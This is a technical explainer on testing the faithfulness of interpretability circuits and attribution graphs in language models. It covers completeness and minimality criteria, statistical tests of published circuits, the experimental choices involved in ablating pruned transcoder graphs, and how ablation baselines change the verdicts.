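The difficulty is the number of subsets. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, and the 55-node attribution graph for an acronym prompt has about 36 quadrillion. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for bad subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers.
- They built subsets greedily. Starting from an empty K, they repeatedly drew a few heads at random and added the one that served best to drive up the incompleteness score.

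The random subsets and the whole groups gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These subsets usually contained heads from several groups, and one had just four heads from three groups. Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets revealed about the parts missing from the circuit.

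They ran the same search on the smaller circuit without backup heads, which had done better on sufficiency than the 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that this "naive" circuit was incomplete, because the model performed far better than the circuit after the same heads were removed from both. Without the name movers, the naive circuit has no heads left to copy the name, while the model can still use its backup heads.

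The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Adding the backup heads had fixed the failures that Wang and colleagues knew how to look for, but not the worst ones.

Yu and colleagues consider sampled subsets too unreliable and measure the complement's task accuracy instead. This takes one experiment and gives one reproducible number. But it leaves out all partial ablations, so it can't show which kinds of damage the circuit fails to account for.

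An attribution graph has nodes only for features that are active on the prompt, so it cannot include backup features that activate only after another feature is ablated, whatever the pruning threshold. If the experimenter ablates the graph and lets features recompute their activations, these backup features may restore some of the behaviour, causing the graph to fail the necessity test.

### Why searches miss redundant parts

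Redundancy also affects which components a search finds in the first place. Noising starts from the normal run and replaces one component's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one component's normal value. Applied to part A of the two-part systems, they measure different things:

| System | Noising A: F(A and B) − F(B) | Denoising A: F(A) − F(∅) |
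|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference between the columns is again the interaction I. Noising misses both parts of the OR system because either part is enough on its own. Denoising misses both parts of the AND system because restoring one has no effect without the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) made this point with a hypothetical three-component circuit.

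Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned it into a search method in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Each gate is a component together with the edges that feed it, and ADDER corresponds to the Sum system. They built each gate in a one-layer toy transformer, where two heads together supply an input x to a third component. That component computes ReLU(x − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR and ReLU(x) for ADDER. If each head that runs adds 1 to x, the AND component outputs 1 only when both heads run, and the OR component outputs 1 when at least one does.

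Most search methods rely on noising, and in the toy model they missed one or both edges of the OR gate. ACDC tests removing one of the two edges and, because this changes nothing, makes the removal permanent. The other edge now matters, so ACDC keeps it, and the search order determines which one survives. Methods that train a mask also keep only one edge, because the penalty on size outweighs any benefit of a second, and the mask's starting values determine which one remains. EAP finds neither, because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact.

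Chen and colleagues work out the smallest set of edges that each goal requires:

- The best faithfulness needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate.
- The best complement score needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit therefore tends to discard exactly the redundant edges that necessity requires.

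Their remedy is to run both interventions and add the results. In ACDC, an edge stays if its combined effect in the two runs exceeds the threshold. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For mask training, they found that the two goals interfere when optimised together, so they train two masks and average them. Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also shows which type of gate an edge belongs to. It belongs to an AND gate if it appears only in the noising circuit, an OR gate if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and an ADDER gate if it appears in both.

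This sorting depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks only because it is smaller, and these will be misclassified as AND edges. Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges. To support this choice, they held the noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that misclassification was acceptable when the sizes were about equal.

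Chen and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit reduced the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. To measure this, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, combining the interventions reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 90 for mask training and 5 for EAP. Some of the reduction for mask training may come simply from averaging two masks.

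Sufficiency hardly changed, except with EAP, where the noising circuits did clearly worse. Chen and colleagues concede that such a small change makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. But their theory predicts little change, because one edge per OR gate is enough for sufficiency. The improvement appears in the complement, as the theory also predicts.

The gates also fit what was known about the Mary and John circuit. Edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads are interchangeable. Edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

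The analysis treats components as switches, which real ones are not, and assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. It also seems to miss the kind of redundancy that Wang and colleagues found. Denoising restores a head's value from the normal run, in which backup heads contribute little, so it is unlikely to reveal what a backup head can do once the name movers are ablated. Finding backup heads requires ablating the main heads and letting the rest of the model recompute.

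### Minimality

A circuit consisting of the whole model is sufficient, necessary and subset-complete, so these criteria need a counterweight. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion requires every component v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v there must be some subset K of the other components for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The choice of K allows for redundancy, because a backup head matters only after the removal of the heads it backs up.

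All 26 heads passed, but some barely did. One of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name passed easily. With the other three heads in its group already removed, removing it lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing either of two backup heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed all the name movers and the heads that oppose them. That drop is about 1% of the full model's logit difference, the smallest effect they accepted. Because K can be chosen freely, 1% is not a demanding standard.

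In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván constructed a case where the criterion fails. Node A does the task perfectly, a second node always adds 1 to the output, and a third always subtracts 1. Removing only one of the constant nodes makes the output wrong, so all three nodes count as necessary and the circuit counts as minimal. But removing both leaves the output unchanged, so A alone is sufficient.

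If we treat the two constant nodes as a single node, that node is useless and the same circuit is no longer minimal. Whether a circuit is minimal therefore depends on how finely we divide the model. This matters for attribution graphs because their users routinely merge similar features into groups. A graph could be minimal feature by feature and still contain a group that does nothing.

Niels and Iván use the same system to argue against subset completeness. The circuit made of A and the node that adds 1 fails the test because it differs from the full model even when K is empty. Removing the extra node fixes this. So a circuit can count as incomplete because it contains too much, and the incompleteness score alone does not show whether to add or remove components. Reporting the score for an empty K separately helps, because a failure there is a failure of sufficiency and is unrelated to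 missing backups.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

How large a score has to be before it counts as a failure is a matter of judgement in all these criteria. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the judgement with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
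- **Independence.** Across prompts, the complement's score should carry no statistical information about the full model's score. This is stricter than a complement score of 0, since a complement can do badly on average and still do slightly better on the prompts that the model finds easy.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

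They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. The others were the Mary and John circuit, a GPT-2 small circuit that chooses a later year ("greater-than"), and two circuits in small transformers, one that continues a repeated sequence ("induction") and one that predicts variable names in Python documentation ("docstring").

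| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Circuits can evidently pass the tests, but none found in a trained model passed all three, and neither GPT-2 small circuit passed any. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the test fails to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

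The failed minimality test is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit mattered, because the two criteria differ. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters in some damaged version of the circuit, whereas Shi and colleagues tested whether each edge matters in the intact one. Backup heads do well on the first test and badly on the second. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of those edges may be useless and others may be backups, but a test on the intact circuit can't distinguish them.

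Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the greater-than circuit and the Mary and John circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. The second, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

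Shi and colleagues also found that, for the two GPT-2 small circuits, removing the circuit took the model further from its normal behaviour than removing everything. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. The corrupted-prompt result would occur if the complement pushed towards the wrong answer, giving a complement score below 0. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it, which is consistent with the AND system and the lone MLP.

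### Stronger forms of minimality

The case of the constant nodes shows that testing components one at a time is too weak. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, the weakest of which comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

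- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
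| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | v₁ |

The three-node circuit of Niels and Iván is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, so the third grade deals with their objection.

A faithful, subset-minimal circuit need not be unique. In this network, v₁ alone meets both conditions, and so does any pair with one component from v₂ and v₃ and the other from v₄ and v₅. These five circuits all have perfect scores, but they use two different mechanisms. The component v₁ copies x₂ directly, while the pairs recover x₂ by cancelling x₁. Choosing the smallest circuit selects v₁, but the full network computes all five, so preferring one for its size is a matter of convenience.

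Finding a subset-minimal circuit is hard in general because a greedy search can get stuck at a locally minimal one. Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass is enough if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The usual faithfulness scores are not monotonic. For example, the naive circuit for Mary and John is within 0.1 of the full model, but the larger circuit that contains it is 0.46 away. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller circuit counts as faithful.

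They guarantee monotonicity by requiring much more of a faithful circuit. It must match the model over a continuous region of inputs, whatever reachable values the components outside the circuit take. (The proof also requires that components can jointly take any combination of their individually reachable values.) If a circuit matches the model for every reachable value of an outside component, adding that component with its true value cannot stop the circuit from matching.

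Under this condition, sufficiency and necessity are dual. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a set of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. In the OR system, the smallest blocking set is A and B together, while in the AND system, A alone is a blocking set and so is B. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, so it is either A or B for OR and both for AND. An algorithm can therefore collect small blocking sets and solve for the smallest circuit that includes a member of each, without testing every possible circuit.

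Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small image-recognition networks, using software that proves bounds on a network's output. They first searched for circuits the usual way, by checking sampled inputs. Depending on the network, only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits stayed within tolerance over the whole input region. The circuits found with proofs all stayed within tolerance by construction and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons against 12.6 on the network that recognizes handwritten digits. But on that network each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for sampling. On one of the other networks, each took close to fifty minutes. Current verification software cannot handle large language models, so tests on their circuits still depend on sampled prompts and subsets.

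## How to run a pruned attribution graph as a circuit

All of these criteria require running the model with some of its parts ablated. This is straightforward for attention heads, because they are components of the model and the experimenter can overwrite their outputs. But most nodes in an attribution graph are transcoder features, which the original model doesn't contain. The graph records what these features contributed during one forward pass, with all the other features active and with attention and normalisation held constant. It doesn't determine what would happen if most of the features were missing. The experimenter therefore has to make several decisions before running the ablation, and a single one of them can double the score.

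A sufficiency test also ablates far more features at once than the usual checks on a graph, which perturb only a few. In the 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues, about 88 features are active on an average token, so a ten-token prompt has nearly 900 active features. Default pruning keeps roughly a tenth of the nodes, so the test ablates about 800 features.

### Which model to run

There are three candidates. With per-layer transcoders, each of them computes the output of an MLP layer in a sufficiency test as

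MLP output = Σ aᵢ dᵢ over the kept features + c + error term

where aᵢ is a feature's activation in the current run, dᵢ is its decoder vector and c is the transcoder's constant offset. The main difference is in the error term.

| Model | Error term | Attention and normalisation | Faithfulness score of the unpruned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | none | recomputed | depends on the transcoders |
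| Local replacement model | copied from the normal run | frozen | 1 by construction |
| Original model with features subtracted | recomputed from the current input | recomputed, unless the experimenter freezes them | 1 by construction |

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran all their interventions on the replacement model for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text as input. To change a feature's activation from a to v, they added (v − a) times its decoder vector to the residual stream. Setting v to 0 ablates the feature.

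A circuit may fail this kind of test because pruning removed something important, or because the replacement model couldn't do the task even with all its features. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model agreed with the original on only half of their test prompts, so the second explanation is a real possibility. Running the unpruned replacement model first shows whether it can do the task.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared the replacement model with the original FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image from a text prompt in four steps. After they replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders, the cosine similarity between the two models' final outputs averaged 0.78, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. When they used the local replacement model for a single step, the average was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step, and they attribute the small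 remaining difference to rounding.

The unpruned local replacement model is sufficient by construction. The test ablates nothing because nothing lies outside the circuit, and the correction terms make the output equal to the original model's, however poor the transcoders are. Only the pruned graph's score is informative, and it measures how much of the behaviour survives pruning.

Mazur and colleagues argue that ablations should be run on the original model. The graph was extracted from the local replacement model, so they think perturbing that model can only confirm the graph. Finding out whether the original model works the same way requires experimenting on it directly.

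This is strictly true of direct effects. It is also true of longer paths as long as no feature switches on or off, because the local replacement model is then linear. Ablating 800 features will probably switch others on or off, so a pruned graph can still fail in the local replacement model. But passing there doesn't show that the original model would respond the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over further layers. They suspect that frozen normalisation distorts the size of the effects. In the original model, removing features usually makes the residual stream smaller, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains, which doesn't happen when the divisor is frozen.

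To ablate a feature in the original model, Mazur and colleagues subtracted its activation times its decoder vector from the output of the corresponding MLP, at one position, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They ablated one feature at a time. Running a pruned graph means ablating every feature outside it, which creates a problem that doesn't arise with single ablations. Suppose an outside feature has an activation of 4 in the normal run, but ablations in earlier layers have already reduced it to 1. Subtracting its normal contribution would in effect set the activation to −3, which is impossible for a transcoder feature. The experimenter should instead recompute the activation from the current input and use that value in the subtraction.

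### What happens to the error nodes

Subtracting features from an MLP's output leaves the reconstruction error in place, and this error can account for much of a circuit's score. Suppose contributions are additive and the logit difference is 0 when everything, including the errors, is ablated. In the full model, the logit difference is 5, with 3 from features and 2 from error nodes. If the pruned graph keeps features that contribute 2, the circuit's logit difference is 4, and half of that comes from the error nodes.

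| Treatment of the errors | Circuit alone | Baseline run | Faithfulness score | Complement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as part of the circuit | 4 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Kept in every run, including the baseline | 4 | 2 | (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.67 | (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.33 |
| Ablated with the rest of the complement | 2 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The baseline run gives the "everything ablated" term in the formula. Under the first row's formula, even a graph with no features would score 2/5 = 0.40, so a high score may have little to do with the features. The same graph would score 0 under the second row's formula, which measures how much of the features' contribution remains after pruning. The second score is therefore suitable for comparing pruning thresholds, but it ignores the two units that the features never explained. The third row's formula penalizes the graph for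 those units, so it is the relevant one for a claim that the features explain the behaviour.

Errors can also bring in information that the ablation was supposed to remove. In the local replacement model, they are fixed at their values from the normal run on the whole prompt. An error node at the final position could therefore carry part of the answer "Mary" even after the experimenter has ablated every feature that detected the name. The original model recomputes the errors from the ablated input, which removes this direct leak, but the errors may still respond to the ablation in ways the graph doesn't describe.

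Pruning complicates the choice further, because the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues ranks error nodes together with the other nodes and may keep only some of them. Taking such a graph literally means keeping the surviving error nodes and ablating the rest. Mazur and colleagues exempt all error nodes from pruning, because dropping them without saying so would make the unexplained part of the computation look like structure that the graph had missed.

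Their graphs suggest how much the treatment of errors can matter. Each graph traces the input to a single target feature (before its activation function) instead of a logit. For targets in the part of the model that processes the image, kept features supplied on average 46% of this input, the model's input embeddings 12% and error nodes 30%. The graph therefore accounts for 58% without the errors and 88% with them. For targets in the part that processes the prompt, the figures are 90% and about 94%, so the treatment of errors makes little difference. The error nodes here also include the contributions of features that the tracing procedure found but had no budget to expand. The percentages are shares of a linear sum, so an ablation could give different ones.

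The graph and the experiment can also treat errors differently. Yang and colleagues include error nodes in their graphs but ran their interventions on a replacement model whose forward pass leaves the errors out.

### Whether later features respond

After ablating a feature, the experimenter can either let later features recompute their activations or clamp them to their normal values. The made-up graph from the explanation of pruning shows the difference. Its token x and error node e feed feature f, x and f feed feature g, and f and g feed the output y. Pruning kept x, f and g and dropped e. Suppose y is the logit difference and each feature's activation is the sum of its inputs.

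| | f | g | y | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.00 |
| e ablated, f and g clamped | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| e ablated, f and g recomputed | 4 | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 | 1.6 + 1.4 = 3 | 0.75 |

If f and g are clamped, ablating e changes nothing, because e reaches the output only through f. If they are recomputed instead, ablating e lowers f by a fifth, f's effects on g and y fall in proportion, and the circuit loses a quarter of the logit difference. With clamping, even a circuit of only f and g, with no input token, would score 1, so clamping can't reveal that a graph lacks the causes of its own features.

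With cross-layer transcoders the choice is harder, because one feature writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Adding a change to all those layers during a forward pass risks counting it twice. In the original model, the layer 3 output may depend on the layer 2 output, so a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3 before the experimenter adds anything there. Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this.

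**Constrained patching** changes a feature's contribution over a chosen range of layers. The experimenter calculates in advance what each MLP in the range would output if only that contribution changed, and clamps the MLPs to those outputs. MLPs after the range compute normally. If the range is layers 1 to 5, changing a feature in layer 1 may affect a feature in layer 3, but the clamped outputs overwrite at least part of the effect the layer 3 feature would have had.

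**Iterative patching** recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so each one responds to changes in earlier layers. This captures the knock-on effects, at least as the replacement model represents them, but it requires encoding and decoding the features again at every layer, and the reconstruction errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking particular edges because it is more precise. They also point out that the first step of a path is almost guaranteed to pass. Suppose the graph contains the path A → B → C → token. With attention frozen, lowering A lowers B because the same decoder and encoder vectors determine both the edge and the result of the experiment. Checking whether C and the token also respond is the informative part of the test.

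The range in constrained patching has to end before the model does, because clamping every MLP, as Ameisen and colleagues warn, would test no hypothesis about how the model responds. Using constrained patching to ablate everything outside a pruned graph does clamp every MLP, since the ablated features usually span nearly every layer and the range has to cover them all. If attention and normalisation are frozen too, the result is a fixed sum of direct contributions to the logits, which one can calculate from the graph's last edges without running the model. Mazur and colleagues hold all MLP outputs constant in the same way when they calculate edges, so a fully clamped test largely repeats the calculation that produced the graph.

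Even when only a few features are changed, the result depends on where the range of layers ends. In the "DAG" example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of changing them to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range included those later features. For each group of features, they reported the range with the largest effect on the logit. Choosing the range this way is reasonable for showing that a mechanism exists, but it would bias a faithfulness or complement score, so those scores need a rule for choosing the range that is fixed in advance.

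To intervene on a feature with the *circuit-tracer* library, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and its new value, and the library returns the new logits and feature activations. The library uses iterative patching by default, so later features respond when the user sets every active feature outside the graph to zero. Hanna and colleagues list constrained and direct-effects patching as alternatives. The library's `ReplacementModel` object bundles a model with its transcoders, so a paper that only mentions using this object leaves unclear whether the transcoders replaced the MLPs during the test.

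### Whether attention is frozen

A frozen attention pattern comes from a run on the whole prompt, before any ablation, so it can give a circuit information that the circuit's own features don't supply. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Induction heads, a known type of attention head, attend to the token after the earlier "Aunt" and copy it, giving "Sally". Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph shows direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, but it doesn't show that the model attended to this token because "Aunt" came before it.

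Suppose we run the graph as a circuit, keeping the "Sally" features and ablating the "Aunt" features. With frozen attention, the head still attends to "Sally" and the circuit produces the right answer. With recomputed attention, the attention pattern depends on what remains in the residual stream, so the head may no longer attend to "Sally", and the graph could fail the test it passed with frozen attention.

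Freezing attention can also hide features that matter. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", without showing how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They later found three features that mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. Ameisen and colleagues think the features probably work by directing attention. If so, ablating them while attention is frozen would have little effect, and a test could wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need them.

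Running the graph with frozen attention tests whether it explains the output given the model's attention patterns, which is all that a standard attribution graph is meant to explain. Recomputing attention tests whether the graph explains the behaviour as a whole. Running both tests shows how much of the result depends on the attention patterns that the graph treats as fixed.

Published experiments differ in how they treat attention. Ameisen and colleagues froze it in their perturbation experiments, while Mazur and colleagues ran their ablations in the otherwise unmodified original model, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The labels "constrained" and "iterative" describe what happens to MLP features, so a report also has to specify how attention was treated.

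Newer graphs that trace attention in addition to the usual paths may be better suited to the stricter test. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the features inside models, has launched graphs of this kind. Tracing attention takes a lot of compute. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a product of information from both, so an explanation has to assign credit to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

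### Nodes or edges

Ablating nodes tests only which features the graph includes. The remaining features can still influence one another through edges that pruning deleted, so testing the pruned graph as a whole requires removing those edges too.

Node tests and edge tests differ greatly with the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues. Removing nine tenths of the nodes would by itself cut the number of edges about 100-fold, if the surviving nodes are as densely connected as the rest. The reported reduction is about 500-fold, so edge pruning must delete roughly four fifths of the remaining edges, all of which a node test leaves working.

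Edge ablation is stricter, but it doesn't always give a lower score. In the made-up graph, the default threshold keeps all the edges between the surviving nodes, while a 94% threshold would delete the negative edge from x to g. If later features recompute, deleting this edge raises g from 1.4 to 2.4 and y from 3 back to 4. The score returns to 1.00 because removing the suppression happens to offset removing the error node.

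Cutting an edge is simple in the local replacement model. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so the experimenter sums only the remaining edges and applies the activation function. In the original model, an edge can't be cut directly because no separate unit computes a transcoder feature. One workaround is to calculate how the feature would change with the transcoder's encoder, then write that change into the MLP output with its decoder. But the transcoder then determines the response to the cut, which gives up some of the advantage of using the original model.

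### Features that were switched off

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but a feature may be inactive because others suppress it. If one source contributes +3 to its input and another contributes −4, the total is −1 and the feature is off. Ablating the second source raises the total to +3 and switches the feature on. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this type in Haiku. Its "can't answer" features switch off for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, and stay on for an invented one, such as Michael Batkin. A pruned graph for a question about Jordan might omit some of the suppressing features, and running it as a circuit could then switch the "can't answer" features back on.

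The experimenter can either let new features switch on or hold every feature outside the graph at zero. If new features can switch on, a circuit that lacks the necessary suppression may fail, which reveals a gap in the explanation. Holding the outside features at zero supplies the missing suppression, which helps the circuit a lot in a model with ten million features. If the list of interventions covers only the features active in the normal run, new ones can switch on by default, perhaps without the experimenter noticing.

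Testing features one at a time will not find all of these cases. In the image model, Mazur and colleagues identified a feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. They gave the model prompts asking for a dog and made 36 images under each condition. Reversing the suppressing feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one only once. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of the images. The intervention strengths also differed between conditions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a combined intervention can activate features that neither intervention activates alone. A sufficiency test on a pruned graph combines hundreds of interventions, so the same thing could happen there.

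To find such features in advance, Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, like the ones about Jordan and Batkin, and focus on features that are active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. A graph can include such a feature once it is known. Mazur and colleagues' method can also trace back from an inactive feature, because it explains the input to the activation function, which has a value whether or not the feature is active.

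### What a report of the test must state

- **Model:** whether the test ran the replacement model, the local replacement model or the original, and whether normalisation was frozen.
- **Errors:** whether the test kept or ablated them, whether they came from the normal run or the current one, and whether the baseline run included them.
- **Later features:** which layers were clamped and which recomputed, with the rule for choosing the range.
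- **Attention:** frozen or recomputed, preferably with results for both.
- **Circuit:** the pruning thresholds, the number of nodes kept, and whether the test ablated nodes or edges.
- **Inactive features:** whether features outside the graph could switch on.
- **Ablation baseline:** the value that replaced each ablated feature and token embedding.
- **Raw results:** the logit differences of the full model, the circuit, the complement and the baseline run, along with the score of the unpruned graph under the same settings.

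## How the ablation baseline changes the verdict

Changing only the ablation baseline can change whether a circuit passes a test. No replacement value is neutral, because later layers process it as if the component had computed it.

### Four baselines

The table lists four baselines for a component whose value on prompt x is a(x).

| Baseline | Replacement value | Question | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
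| Zero | 0 | Can the model manage with no output from the component? | Later layers may never have received a zero from it |
| Mean | average of a over a dataset | Does the model need what varies across the dataset? | The result depends on the dataset |
| Resample | a(x′), from another prompt x′ | Does the model need what differs between the two prompts? | It pushes the model towards the answer for x′ |
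| Optimal | the constant with the lowest average loss | How well could the model do without the component's information? | The fitted constant may help the circuit |

Zero ablation removes any constant offset. It can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, because an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero.

Mean ablation keeps the offset but can also produce unnatural values. If a component outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes.

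Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different prompt. This may be a random prompt from the same task or a counterfactual, which matches the original except for the information under study. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B example sums in which every answer was one too high. The model continued this pattern on 86% of test prompts. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with the same heads' outputs on prompts with correct sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Together, the six heads evidently carry the information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

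### Retesting known circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter for circuits that other researchers had published. They identify six ways in which ablation experiments differ:

- the granularity of the graph, whose nodes may be layers, heads, neurons or sparse features
- whether the experiment ablates nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
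- the ablation baseline
- whether a component belongs to the circuit at every token position or only at some
- whether the experiment ablates parts of a normal run or restores normal values in a run on a corrupted prompt
- whether it changes the circuit or the complement

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Some of the seemingly minor differences matter. For example, researchers can test sufficiency by ablating the circuit's complement in a normal run or by restoring the circuit's values in a corrupted run. Restored values carry information about the normal prompt, which can then spread through edges outside the circuit. Ablating all of those edges prevents this.

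Miller and colleagues' main case was the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which left intact some edges between the circuit's heads that they had not listed. Miller and colleagues varied the test and measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the percentage |
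|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore token positions | lower |
| Average over more prompts | steadily higher |
| Take the percentage on each prompt, then average | substantially higher |

The test that most closely matches the circuit as described ablates edges at specific token positions. Its median result was well over 100%, meaning that on a typical prompt the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The original figure of 87% was therefore measured on a circuit with extra edges. Miller and colleagues think a different test might have led the original researchers to include different edges and so describe a different algorithm.

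The averaging dataset probably affects the result because an average over few prompts still leans towards the particular names in them. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, so their average acts partly like a resampled value and pushes the model towards certain wrong names. Averaging over more prompts weakens this push.

The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to about 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence rather than second. Because errors on individual prompts can cancel in the average, Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case too.

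The docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation, was just as sensitive. Its discoverers ablated heads with resampled values and counted how often the right name ranked first. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Respecting the circuit's token positions sharply lowered its accuracy, whereas ignoring them lowered the result on the Mary and John task. So we can't assume that a given change always makes a test stricter.

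The choice of baseline had its clearest effect on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With the whole model mean-ablated, it named the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With values resampled from a prompt about a player of another sport, neither the fully ablated model nor the circuit ever named the right sport, whereas the circuit did much better with mean ablation.

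The replacement values favour a different sport, and the circuit has to outweigh them to get the answer right, so it could still have information about the athlete despite its 0% accuracy here. Miller and colleagues don't count this result against the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything needed for the task.

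### The ablation as part of the task

These results might only mean that some of the tests are wrong. To check, Miller and colleagues used two small transformers compiled from short programs, where the true computation is known. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the model compiled from it, one edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the only information the model uses from that edge is each token's position.

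Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation preserves the positional information that the edge carries, and the edge is unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys that information, which makes the edge essential. Both circuits are correct, but for different tasks, because only the zero-ablation task includes working out the positions.

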